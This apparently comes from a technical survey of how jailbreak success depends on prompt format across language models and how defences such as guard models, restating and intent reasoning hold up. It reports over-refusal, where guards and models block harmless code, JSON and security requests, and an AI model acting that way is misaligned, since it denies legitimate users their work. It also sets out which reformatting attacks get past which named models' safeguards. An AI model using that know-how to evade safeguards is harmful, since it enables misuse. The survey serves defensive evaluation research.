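p = σ(θ − z + c)

Here p is the probability that an answer gets the label 1. Each tested language model has its own θ, each request its own z, and each prompt style, such as slang or a cipher, its own c. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Without c, this is the Rasch model, a formula from 1960 for analysing tests, in which θ is a person's ability and z is the difficulty of a question. *Models*, part of torch-measure's software documentation, also subtracts difficulty from ability.

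The meaning of the signs depends on the label 1, which AIMS Lab doesn't define. SORRY-Bench's human labels use 1 for fulfilment and 0 for refusal, but the lab's practice varies between datasets. In its *h4rm3l*, a set of jailbreak results, 1 means that the attack succeeded, while for the toxic prompts in its *OR-Bench*, a test of over-refusal, 1 means that the model refused.

| Term | If 1 means a harmful answer | If 1 means a refusal |
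|---|---|---|
| Higher θ (model) | The model complies more | The model refuses more |
| Higher z (request) | The request gets fewer harmful answers | The request gets fewer refusals |
| Higher c (style) | The style draws more harmful answers | The style draws more refusals |

The lab probably kept the original labels, so 1 means a harmful answer in the rest of this section. Swapping the labels would only reverse all three signs, because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x).

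The role of c is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a harmful answer divided by the chance of any other:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − z + c

Suppose slang raises the log-odds of a harmful answer by 1, compared with a plain request, for every model and every request. The increase in percentage points still depends on how likely a harmful answer was with the plain request. A 5% chance becomes 12.5%, an increase of 7.5 points, while a 50% chance becomes 73%, an increase of 23 points. Unequal increases in percentage points are therefore not enough to show that a format acts differently on two models.

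If each format has the same c for all models, the formats must rank in the same order for every model. For example, if c is higher for slang than for role-play, every request is more likely to get a harmful answer in slang, whichever model receives it. Averaging over the same requests preserves that order, as does allowing the same number of tries in both formats. By the same reasoning, a model with a higher θ must, in every format, give harmful answers more often than a model with a lower θ.

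The AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Models* calls this condition single cancellation. It holds for any function that rises with θ − z + c, so a reversal would still contradict the model if σ were replaced with another increasing curve.

The lab's fit used 7,200 labelled answers from 31 models to 450 requests in 19 conditions. These numbers match an earlier edition of the dataset, which had 16 answers per request. The fit looks good at first, because on the fifth of the data that the lab held back, the formula gave a randomly chosen answer labelled 1 a higher probability than a randomly chosen one labelled 0 in 88.3% of comparisons.

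But models and requests differ so much that a formula could do this well even if its c were badly wrong for some models. Each combination of model and condition has only about 12 answers, with fewer for most rewritten styles. Eight of the 31 models got the same label on every answer, so their θ is infinite and their answers provide no information about style.

### SQL and JSON on two models

Yoosuf and colleagues tested models from 2024 on the same 159 harmful requests, rewritten as JSON records and as SQL queries. Four of their results show a clear failure of the uniform model. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent and the differences in percentage points.

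| | JSON | SQL | SQL minus JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.0 | 88.7 | +71.7 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 78.6 | 76.7 | −1.9 |
| Claude minus Llama | −61.6 | +12.0 | +73.6 |

The interaction is the difference between the two differences:

(88.7 − 17.0) − (76.7 − 78.6) = 73.6 points

Its margin of error is about 12 points if the samples are treated as independent. Switching from JSON to SQL raised the attack success rate by 71.7 points on Claude and lowered it by 1.9 points on Llama, an average increase of 34.9 points. The switch multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 38 on Claude and by 0.9 on Llama.

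On Llama, the gap between the two formats could easily be due to chance, but the order of the two models reverses. Llama's ASR was 61.6 points higher than Claude's on JSON, so Llama should have the higher θ and the higher ASR on SQL as well. But Claude's ASR was 12.0 points higher on SQL, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and no value of c could produce both results.

Safety training doesn't fully explain this reversal. Llama answered SQL prompts with endless hyphens, which lowered its ASR even though it hadn't refused. Both models refused JSON more often than SQL, by 73.1 points on Claude and 12.9 on Llama, so the refusal rates alone don't show a reversal. Claude's frequent refusal of JSON therefore accounts for most of the difference in how format affected the two models, but Llama's trouble with SQL may have contributed as much to the reversal.

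In SORRY-Bench, role-play drew more harmful answers than a logical appeal on Mistral-7B but far fewer on GPT-4o, and both gaps are well beyond chance. The persuasion prompts may have changed what some requests asked for, but the two models received the same prompts, so a single value of c for each style cannot fit both models.

An extra term repairs the formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − z + c + δ

where δ has its own value for each combination of model and format. If every δ is zero, all models share one ranking of formats. torch-measure includes a more elaborate statistical model with a term of this kind. It starts from the assumption that these terms are usually small, so a tester with few answers per combination will get estimates close to zero whether or not the formats really act alike.

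Interactions also take more data to estimate than format effects, because they combine four rates instead of two. With 440 requests per cell and rates around 30%, the margin of error is about 6 points for a format effect and almost 9 for an interaction. Halving either margin would take four times as many requests.

### How far the best method depends on the model

Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this question in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*. They tried 70 known jailbreak methods on 15 open models, from 270 million to 120 billion parameters, and report results on 1,239 harmful requests in six domains, such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. They then tested whether choosing methods for a particular model works better than using the same one everywhere. For this they used bandit algorithms, which learn from trial results which option succeeds most often.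 Only some of the 70 methods are reformatting as defined here, and nearly all of the material is in English.

The methods that worked best on OpenAI's two open models, the gpt-oss models, were different from those that worked best on other models. One of the most successful methods averaged 73% over all 15 models but reached only 6% on the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss. Methods chosen for that model reached 49%.

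Choices of method transferred much better between most of the other models. Shukla and colleagues learned which methods to use by testing them on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, then applied those choices to the 27-billion version. The attack success rate was 87%, 2 points lower than when they learned on the larger model directly. Choices learned on Llama-3.3-70B reached 83% to 91% on four Gemma models and a small DeepSeek model. These results suggest that the ranking is similar across these models, at least near the top, though the rates could also be high because many methods work on them.

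The study also tested choosing among only the ten methods that were least successful on average. Picking one at random for each request gave an average ASR of about 20%, while several of the learned ways of choosing reached about 50%. Each of the ten may work well on some model, or one or two of them may work fairly well on every model, so this is only suggestive evidence of an interaction between method and model.

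The best method depended much less on the subject of the request. When Shukla and colleagues held back each domain in turn and had the algorithms learn from the other five, the average ASR changed by at most about 6 points. In this test, the most successful algorithm that saw only one method's result at a time scored between 81.8% in healthcare and 87.6% in finance. Algorithms that also considered each request's wording did worse, averaging 47% to 70%, compared with 73% to 86% for those that ignored it. Shukla and colleagues don't know why, but the wording may hardly affect which method is best, or the algorithms may be at fault.

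Technical difficulty mattered more. Without any jailbreak, the attack success rate averaged 39% on simple requests and 50% on complex ones, which use specialist vocabulary. Across all methods, the gap averaged about 9 percentage points, but it reached 26 for some. A technical question may also be easier to mistake for legitimate work, or may actually be less harmful, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

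The absolute rates deserve some caution, and comparisons between methods on the same model are more informative. Models already answered 44% of the requests harmfully without a jailbreak, which suggests that their developers had not trained them to refuse many of these requests. The judge, Gemma-3-27B, was also one of the tested models, although it agreed with 94.71% of the labels in a validation set. The headline ASR of 97% was measured with five methods allowed per request.

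### What could cause the differences

A ranking can differ between two models for several reasons, and each would leave a different pattern in the results.

| Possible source | Pattern it predicts | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Formats covered in safety training | Many refusals in covered formats and few in others, with good answers to harmless requests in both | Copies of one model that learned to refuse in different formats |
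| Reading ability | Irrelevant answers to harmful and harmless requests alike | Requests in one format, with understanding and refusal scored separately |
| Size | A steady change from small to large models | Models of several sizes with the same training |
| Generation | A change from one release to the next | Successive releases that differ in only one respect |
| Reasoning before answering | Fewer harmful answers when the model reasons about what a format conceals | One model with reasoning switched on and off |
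| Filters around the model | Blocked answers that reappear when the model runs alone | The same model with and without its filters |

Only two of the possible explanations have come close to being tested. Li and colleagues taught Llama-3-8B an invented code and showed that a model can become skilled in a new format before it reliably refuses harmful requests in it. Ratings of how well models understood Yoruba and Pidgin separated the requests they had not understood from those they had refused. Neither experiment explains why the same formats rank differently in two commercial models. Anthropic's safety training may have covered JSON more thoroughly, which could explain the difference between Claude and Llama, but this is a guess because the training data is private.

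Model size seems to affect overall vulnerability more than the ranking of formats. In StructTransform, the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had a lower ASR than the 3-billion version on plain requests, JSON and SQL, as a lower θ would produce. The gap between SQL and JSON was +3.1 points on the small model and −1.9 on the large one, but this change is well within its margin of error of 12 points.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because Yoosuf and colleagues ran the small model on their own machines and the large one through OpenRouter, where filters may have been active. When prompts were rewritten as verse, smaller models gave harmful answers less often in OpenAI's GPT-5 series but more often among its open models.

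TELUS Digital, a technology services company, reports that models with 10 billion parameters or fewer failed to resist attacks 86% of the time, and large models much less often. It also attributes almost all of a 7.7-point gap between Chinese and Western models to the larger number of small models in the Chinese group. These figures come from a vendor's summary and concern average resistance, so they do not show whether small and large models are weak against the same formats.

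**Generation.** A new release can rank formats very differently from its predecessor. Zhou and Wang ranked nine prompt changes by harmfulness on three open models, and Spearman's rank correlation measures how well any two of those rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a change's two ranks and n is 9. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Gemma 4 and Gemma 3, two generations from the same developer, have a correlation of only 0.37. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, from different developers, reach 0.85. Role-play accounts for much of the contrast, falling from third place on Gemma 3 to last on Gemma 4.

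With nine prompt changes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be distinguishable from zero, so the agreement between Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 is unlikely to be due to chance. The low correlation between the two Gemma models is less certain, and they also differ in size (31 billion and 12 billion parameters). Still, a tester who assumed that the new Gemma would have the old one's weaknesses would have been wrong about role-play.

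The evidence on reasoning before answering is mixed. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, had an attack success rate of 78% when Yoosuf and colleagues gave it at most four structured attempts per request. OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 answered far fewer learner's questions than GPT-4o did. But these models also differ in safety training and general ability, and neither test compared the same model with and without reasoning, so o3's low rate can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

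**Filters.** A filter that detects harmful content better in some formats than in others could make the ranking of formats differ between systems, even if the underlying models were identical. Shukla and colleagues applied methods learned on Llama-3.1-8B to Grok, xAI's commercial system, and got an attack success rate of 21%, far below most of their results on open models. They could not see which filters were active, and the rate varied with the settings and the time of day. The low rate could come from Grok's safety training, from filters or from a different ranking of methods.

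Differences between developers reflect most of these causes together. In the verse test, poems raised the ASR by an average of 62 points on DeepSeek's models and 3 on Anthropic's. That contrast doesn't hold for every format. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 0.60% of the poems but to 58% of translated requests in Yoruba, well above DeepSeek 3.2's 30%. The two tests used different requests and judges, but these differences are very unlikely to explain a contrast that large.

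### Where current models stand

Public comparisons of current models mostly measure resistance to attack in general. They also tend to test deployed products, including any guard models and other filters, rather than the bare model. Researchers can run the bare model themselves if its developer has released it.

MLCommons compares each system's performance on ordinary harmful requests with its performance under a fixed set of jailbreak attacks. According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, the attacks include role-play, misdirection and encoding. The MLCommons white paper defines the result, called the resilience gap, as

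resilience gap = safe answers without attack (%) − safe answers under attack (%)

MLCommons tested 39 models for its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, and none did as well under attack as on the baseline. If every answer is either safe or harmful, the drop in performance equals the ASR under attack minus the ASR on the baseline, so it is a format effect averaged over many attacks. This is strong evidence that the problem is general, but the average doesn't show which systems are weak against encoding and which against role-play. The results also don't name the systems, so readers can't look up a particular model.

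The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on two years of government testing. According to the accompanying announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, safeguards are improving, but testers could still get past every system's safeguards in some way. The trade association techUK summarises the report as finding that protection varies substantially between developers and between kinds of misuse. The report aggregates results to show broad trends, so readers can learn little from it about any one format.

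*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, announced a ranking of named models by how much it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The July 2026 ranking compared the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. Cost is useful to defenders because it reflects the effort needed to find a method that works, but two models could cost the same to attack and be weak against entirely different formats.

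Most format-by-format results for named models come from the separate academic tests discussed so far. The table lists the newest models that each kind of test covered.

| Format | Newest models tested |
|---|---|
| Lists, numbering and code layout | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-235B |
| Requests as JSON or SQL | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 |
| Learner's questions and past tense | Gemma 4, Qwen3.8-27B |
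| Verse | GPT-5 series, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-Max |
| Persuasion | Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5.1 |
| African languages | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.3 |

The table does not give a fair ranking of formats for any single model, because no model appears in every row and the tests used different requests, judges and numbers of tries. The comparison of JSON and SQL requests includes no models newer than 2024. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 were tested without added filters, because Zhou and Wang had to control the first word of each answer. The results for Claude, GPT and Grok include the effects of any filters the provider or an intermediary applied.

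### What an average conceals

A profile lists a model's ASR for each format and for plain requests. Averaging those rates can put models in the wrong order for some purposes. The next table uses the JSON and SQL results for three of the 2024 models.

| Model | JSON (%) | SQL (%) | Average (%) | Higher of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.0 | 88.7 | 52.9 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 78.6 | 76.7 | 77.7 | 78.6 |
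| GPT-4o | 62.3 | 96.2 | 79.3 | 96.2 |

Claude's average attack success rate (ASR) is about 25 points lower than Llama's, but an attacker who knew each model's weaker format would have had a success rate about 10 points higher on Claude. GPT-4o and Llama have almost the same average, yet GPT-4o's ASR was 34 points higher with SQL than with JSON, while Llama's did not differ measurably between the two. A developer using GPT-4o would have had good reason to work on SQL first, which the average doesn't show.

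The average also depends on which formats the tester includes. In StructTransform, Claude's mean ASR was 18% over the four data formats and 86% over the two query languages, so adding more data formats to the test would make the same model look safer. Weighting the formats by how often users send them would make the average easier to interpret, but it would still understate the risk from an attacker who picks a rare format.

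According to AIMS Lab, we can rely on a total score only if knowing which items produced it adds no information about the language model beyond the total. The Rasch model meets this condition, but a statistical model with large interactions doesn't, because two language models with equal totals can fail on different formats.

If a tester tries twenty formats with 50 requests each, the highest rate in the profile will probably overstate that format's true rate by chance, so the format needs a second test on new requests. Profiles also need refusal rates and results for harmless requests in the same formats. Without them, the hyphens Llama produces in response to SQL prompts would be mistaken for resistance to the SQL format.

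Cisco recommends publishing the attack success rate for each family of attack strategies with every model release, and holding back deployment if results get worse on the three most successful procedures. It also proposes a manual review of any model whose rate for single prompts differs from its rate for conversations by more than 15 points. Applying these rules to formats would have flagged Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its 72-point gap between SQL and JSON, even though it gave a harmful answer to only one of the 159 plain requests.

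## Which defences hold when the format changes

Developers can defend against reformatted requests during training, before a request reaches the model, while the model processes it, and after the model has written an answer. The table shows how each defence works and which formats it should cover in principle.

| Defence | What goes in | What it decides | Formats it should cover |
|---|---|---|---|
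| Training on reformatted requests | Example requests in many forms, with good responses | Whether the model refuses | Those in the examples, and similar ones |
| Restating the input | The request, rewritten in plain language | Whether the model receives the request | Any that the rewriting model can read |
| Reasoning about purpose | The request as sent | What the user wants, then whether to help | Any whose purpose the model can work out |
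| Screening the output | The answer, sometimes with the request | Whether the user receives the answer | Any, if the guard model can read the answer |

None of the four defences has worked in every format researchers tried, and some of the versions that blocked harmful requests most often also blocked most harmless ones.

### Training on collected tactics

The best-known early example is WildTeaming, a program that searched logs of real chatbot conversations for the tricks people use to get harmful answers. According to *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), the program found about 105,000 instances of 5,688 distinct tactics. Some tactics reformat the request, for example as a data file, while others add role-play or an excuse. Language models then used the tactics to disguise both harmful and harmless requests.

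The resulting dataset has 262,000 examples in four groups: harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and disguised form. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, on general examples plus different parts of this dataset. All results are percentages.

| Safety examples used | ASR, plain requests | ASR, disguised requests | Harmless disguised requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
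| Plain only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Harmful only, plain and disguised | 5.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| All four groups | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Training on plain examples taught the model to refuse plain harmful requests, but most disguised ones still succeeded. This is controlled evidence that what safety training covers matters, at least for these tactics on this model. The model trained on harmful examples alone refused over half of the harmless disguised requests, so it had partly learned to refuse the disguise itself. Adding harmless disguised examples removed almost all of this over-refusal and raised the attack success rate by only 1.5 points.

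The full dataset hardly affected general ability. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 5.84 to 6.29, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 75.9% to 74.6%.

The 1.7% was measured on requests disguised by the same program, so it doesn't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar format. On a separate set of jailbreak templates written by people, the ASR fell from 66.0% to 14.0%, a large but less complete improvement. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) also warns that models trained on known attacks often fail on new ones.

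### Hardened models and unfamiliar syntax

Two other training methods target harm itself instead of a list of tactics, so in principle they should work in any format. Circuit breakers penalise the internal activity that accompanies harmful output. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity during training and teaches it to behave safely anyway. Yoosuf and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3 8B trained with each method, along with several ordinary models. They wrote each of the 159 HarmBench requests in eight structured versions, one of them in a syntax that GPT-4o invented, and tried each version once.

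At first, the versions that included an encoding never succeeded on the hardened models. Yoosuf and colleagues attribute this to the small models' limited ability. When they used a simpler encoding, at least one of the eight versions succeeded for 90% or more of the requests. Latent adversarial training noticeably reduced the success of the versions with that encoding, but not enough to protect the model against all eight.

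Across all models, a single version succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, and at least one of the eight versions succeeded for 93.5% of requests. The second figure is higher because it allows eight tries per request. Both figures come from formats that had done well in earlier tests, so they reflect a hard test rather than the average format. Still, neither way of hardening a model gave it general protection against unfamiliar syntax.

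### Restating the request in plain language

A guard model may recognise a harmful request written as a sentence but miss it in another format. To correct for this, a language model can first restate each request in a sentence or two, without answering it, and the guard then checks the restatement. For the bread program, the guard would receive something like "The user wants a white bread recipe with quantities and baking times." If the guard approves, the main model answers the original request.

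Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tested this method on 100 HarmBench requests in eleven formats, five in text and six in images. They used five guard models and two small open models that accept images. Restating lowered the attack success rate in nine of the eleven formats, but in code it raised the rate from 36% to 52%.

The guards had blocked 97.4% of the plain requests and 43.4% of the same requests in code form. After the code versions were restated, the guards blocked only 18% to 27% of them. Llama Guard 3 had the largest drop, from 94% of the code versions to 21% on one of the two models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the harm in the code prompts lies in the program the model has to complete, and that a short description leaves it out.

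A guard can also screen both the restatement and the text it was made from. The table gives results for two guards in front of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A harmful request counts as a success if it worked in any of the eleven formats. All figures are percentages, and the ASR has a margin of 8 to 10 points.

| Set-up | ASR, WildGuard | Harmless refused, WildGuard | ASR, Llama Guard 3 | Harmless refused, Llama Guard 3 |
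|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 89 | 25.8 | 89 | 25.8 |
| Guard sees the input as sent | 77 | 48.2 | 66 | 29.0 |
| Guard sees the restatement | 68 | 62.3 | 78 | 33.2 |
| Guard sees both texts | 43 | 83.3 | 49 | 35.5 |

Screening both texts gave the lowest ASR with each guard, but the system with WildGuard then refused five out of six harmless requests. These requests came from OR-Bench-Hard and were chosen because they sound harmful, so everyday users would meet fewer refusals. Half of them were in images, where most of the added refusals from restating occurred. On text alone, restating lowered WildGuard's over-refusal from 79% to 68%, which makes the method more attractive for a service that accepts only text. Restating roughly doubled the running time and the number of calls to the main model.

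SemanticSmooth, a related defence, has the main model answer several paraphrases of the request and chooses among the answers by majority vote. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, a study by largely the same team, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that it cut the ASR on InternVL3-8B from 57% to 2% for requests written as code, but only from 39% to 30% for requests written in formal logic. The defence probably works on code because the model answers a paraphrase instead of the code. But the team tested harmless requests only in plain form, so the study doesn't show whether a programmer's harmless code would stay intact when paraphrased.

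### Asking what the user wants

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained models to write down the user's intention before answering. Their training data paired 100 disguised harmful requests with the plain request behind each one, and included five to ten times as many harmless requests treated in the same way. The harmless examples matter because a model that learned to look for bad intentions everywhere would refuse too many harmless requests.

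The models were tested on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, for an automatic method that keeps rewriting a request until it succeeds or runs out of tries.

| Model | No added defence | Ordinary safety training | Prompt to analyse intention | Trained to state intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88 | 98 | 32 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99 | 100 | 89 | 22 |
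| GPT-4.1 mini | 98 | 96 | 60 | 40 |

Training models to state the intention behind a request worked clearly better than training them further on plain refusals. However, only the first kind of training included disguised requests, so some of the gain could come from seeing those examples rather than from the reasoning. Asking for an analysis in the prompt isolates the effect of reasoning better, and it helped Llama far more than Qwen.

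An attack counted as a success only if the answer was rated 10 out of 10 for harmfulness. On GPT-4.1 mini, the average rating was still 6.5 after training. Since 40% of the answers scored 10, the other 60% must have averaged about 4.2, so many of the attacks counted as failures probably still got some help from the model.

Yeo and colleagues report that their method caused fewer refusals of harmless requests than the other defences they tested. But the attacks in their main test were mostly stories, templates and rewordings. They left out a cipher attack because it succeeded less than half the time even without a defence, and they did not test lists or data records. The method should cover those formats, but the study doesn't show that it does.

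*ARMOR* (2025) uses a longer chain of reasoning, in which the model identifies the disguise and then the purpose. The model also learns to label harmless prompts as having no disguise. *IntentionReasoner* (2025) has a separate guard model do the reasoning. With a 7-billion-parameter guard, the average attack success rate over five attacks fell from 58.4% to 0.8% on DeepSeek-V3. With a 3-billion-parameter guard, one of the attacks still succeeded 34% of the time, so the guard's ability seems to matter. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the guard refuses harmless requests in the same disguises.

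The best evidence on whether reasoning protects a model against unfamiliar syntax comes from o1, a 2024 model that had learned to recall and apply written safety policies before answering. To save money, Yoosuf and colleagues tried the first format on all 159 requests and each later format only on the requests where the earlier ones had failed. The first format got harmful answers to 46.5% of the requests, and three more raised the total to 66.0%, 73.0% and 77.9%. Reasoning evidently didn't stop o1 from giving harmful answers, though the later formats succeeded on a falling share of the harder requests that were left, about 36%, 20% and 19%.

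### Screening the answer

Screening the output with a guard should depend least on the format of the request, because the guard classifies the model's answer. If a user writes a request for a bread recipe as an SQL query and the model returns a table of ingredients, the guard only has to recognise a recipe. This works only if the guard can interpret the answer.

*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models on prompts, on the reasoning that models write before answering, and on final answers. Encrypted instructions caused the worst results at all three stages. It scored the guards by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that the guard flags):

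F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On final answers to encrypted instructions, two of the strongest guards, YuFeng-XGuard-8B and PolyGuard-8B, had F1 scores of only 35.2% and 29.9%. For YuFeng-XGuard-8B, this means that precision, recall or both were no higher than 35.2%. It could have caught just 21% of the harmful answers with no false alarms, or caught all of them with 79% of its alarms false. Neither extreme would make a dependable filter, and F1 alone doesn't show which error was more common.

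PolyGuard-8B did much better on prompts across all the attacks in the test, missing 9.6% of unsafe prompts and flagging 9.1% of safe ones. A defence can therefore do well overall but very poorly on a single format.

Some systems screen an answer while the model is still writing it. The guard described in *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) scores every token and takes the highest score as the risk of the whole answer. This lets it stop a harmful answer early, but gives a long answer more chances to set off a false alarm. *Any-Depth Alignment* uses the main model's ability to recognise harm partway through an answer. It refused almost no harmless requests on seven standard tests, including a coding test, while a competing training method often refused more than 10%.

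### Whose refusal was it?

Published results usually credit all of a guarded system's refusals to the guard, including those that came from the main model. Zhang and colleagues separated the two in August 2026:

guard's share = guard blocks / (guard blocks + model refusals)

The calculation is easy because a request blocked by the guard never reaches the main model, so the two cannot refuse the same request. The guard also always refuses with the same text, which makes its blocks easy to count.

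The three figures in the study's title come from changing what the guard, WildGuard, receives. WildGuard reads only text, so when the harmful request was in an image, it never received the request and produced 0% of the refusals. When it received reformatted text, as it would in a real service, it produced 41% to 45%. When the evaluators gave it the plain request behind the reformatted one, it produced 99%. A real service couldn't do this because it doesn't have the plain version, but Zhang and colleagues found that some test software makes this substitution easy to make by accident.

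The next table shows results for plain requests and two reformatted versions. The guard received exactly what the user sent. Each row covers 100 requests, and ASR is in percent.

| Model and format | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share (%) | ASR without guard | ASR with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, plain | 100 | 0 | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| InternVL3-8B, code | 28 | 34 | 45 | 57 | 48 |
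| InternVL3-8B, formal logic | 30 | 44 | 41 | 39 | 25 |
| Pixtral-12B, plain | 100 | 0 | 100 | 45 | 0 |
| Pixtral-12B, code | 28 | 35 | 44 | 60 | 44 |
| Pixtral-12B, formal logic | 30 | 43 | 41 | 51 | 31 |

WildGuard blocked every plain request but fewer than a third of the reformatted ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the share of refusals that came from WildGuard is a poor measure of how much harm it prevented. On plain requests to InternVL3-8B, it produced all the refusals but lowered the attack success rate by only 5 points, because the model would hardly ever have given a harmful answer anyway. On Pixtral-12B, it also produced all the refusals but lowered the rate by 45 points.

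For the reformatted requests, the guard lowered the ASR by 9 to 20 percentage points, though the smallest drop could be due to chance. If the main model treats the requests that the guard lets through the same way as it would without a guard, between a third and two-thirds of the blocks prevented a harmful answer. The other blocks stopped requests that the model would have refused or answered harmlessly anyway.

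The middle figure in the title also depends on how one counts refusals. The refusal judge and the harm judge sometimes both flagged the same answer, as they did for 13 of the 100 code requests to InternVL3-8B. Excluding answers that the harm judge flagged raises the guard's share of refusals from 41–45% to 43–57%. The study's description of the guard as the minority source of refusals therefore holds for formal logic but not clearly for code.

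### What programmers and analysts pay

Programmers and analysts routinely send code, lists and JSON, so a guard that treats these formats as suspicious would flag many harmless requests. Llama Guard 3, which caught merged lists more often than the original conversations, has this problem with code. Zhang and colleagues found that it flagged 10% of harmless requests in plain form and 61% in code form. None of the other four guards showed this effect.

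Ordinary programming rarely causes such false alarms. In the *SingProbe Technical Report*, the same Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the tasks in MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises, and none of the answers to them. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that its guard, HERALD, raised no false alarms on a coding test with any of four models, but flagged 3% to 6% of the everyday instructions in another set. The false alarms seem to come from combining a structured format with a sensitive-sounding subject, not from code itself.

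The share of harmless requests that a defence blocks can vary several-fold depending on which requests are tested. In the attribution study, WildGuard blocked 78% of harmless plain requests chosen to sound harmful, but 13% of ordinary ones. Llama Guard 3 blocked 10% and 1%, respectively.

Security professionals are likely to encounter higher refusal rates. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, and the models refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 30.5% when prompts contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% otherwise.

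Added rules can have similar effects on coding agents. *SkillShield* (2026) tested 36 configurations of its security instructions on 731 harmless software tasks. With 32 of them, agents refused at most 0.68% of the tasks, but with the worst configuration they refused 16.3%. Its rules came from past failures and described broad warning signs, which harmless tasks can share. Five older defences caused no refusals, but the test didn't check whether the agents finished the work.

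A defence can make a model less useful without making it refuse. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) studied training against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), which is a different problem from harmful requests. The share of tasks that ended in a timeout or a chain of errors rose from 13.3% for the original Llama-3-8B to 36.1% after one kind of training, an increase that an evaluator who counts only refusals would miss. Another kind led the model to refuse about 70% of harmless samples that contained trigger words, including documentation on how to "ignore" whitespace.

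### Testing a defence across formats

Evaluators should test a defence on formats that its developers did not use to build it. If the developers trained a model on JSON, an evaluator could test it on both YAML and SQL, because a good result on YAML alone might only show that the training covers data formats. The developers should also finish the defence before the evaluator chooses the test formats. Zhang and colleagues came close to this by adding four attacks six weeks after settling the wording of their restating prompt.

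The same team repeated its test on 100 more HarmBench requests and found no significant difference from the first set in any of the 32 comparisons after correcting for multiple tests. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on the original requests, but the team did not test formats outside the eleven.

**Include harmless requests in the same formats.** The simplest design has four cells: harmful and harmless requests, each in plain form and in the format under test. The evaluator can then calculate how well a guard separates the two kinds of request in each format:

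discrimination = harmful requests blocked (%) − harmless requests blocked (%)

Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of harmful requests both in plain form and in code, but the share of harmless requests it blocked rose from 10% in plain form to 61% in code. The gap between the two block rates therefore fell from 84 points to 33. A test with only harmful requests would show no format effect.

Existing collections can supply some of the harmless requests. *PurpCode* (2025) describes two sets of harmless programming requests that contain security terms, one with 589 requests and the other with 750. An evaluator would still need to write each request in both plain and structured form, and add lists, code and JSON from daily work. The test should also check whether the answers remain useful.

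Refusal rates should be reported separately for each type of answer requested. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) cites an unpublished test of 13 coding models, which refused harmful requests for explanations more often than matching requests for working code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 points, so a single refusal rate for a set containing both kinds of request would depend heavily on the proportion of each.

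For each format, the report should give the ASR with and without the defence, how often the guard blocks requests, how often the model itself refuses, and how often harmless requests are refused. The guard must receive only what it would receive in a real service. The share of requests that succeed in at least one format is also useful, because averages across formats can hide it. In the eleven-format test, the averages were about a quarter of that share.

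A single format can change the combined result for a defence. When Zhang and colleagues counted all eleven formats, restating brought no significant improvement for any of the ten pairs of guard and model, after correction for multiple tests. It brought a significant improvement for nine of the ten pairs when they left out code.
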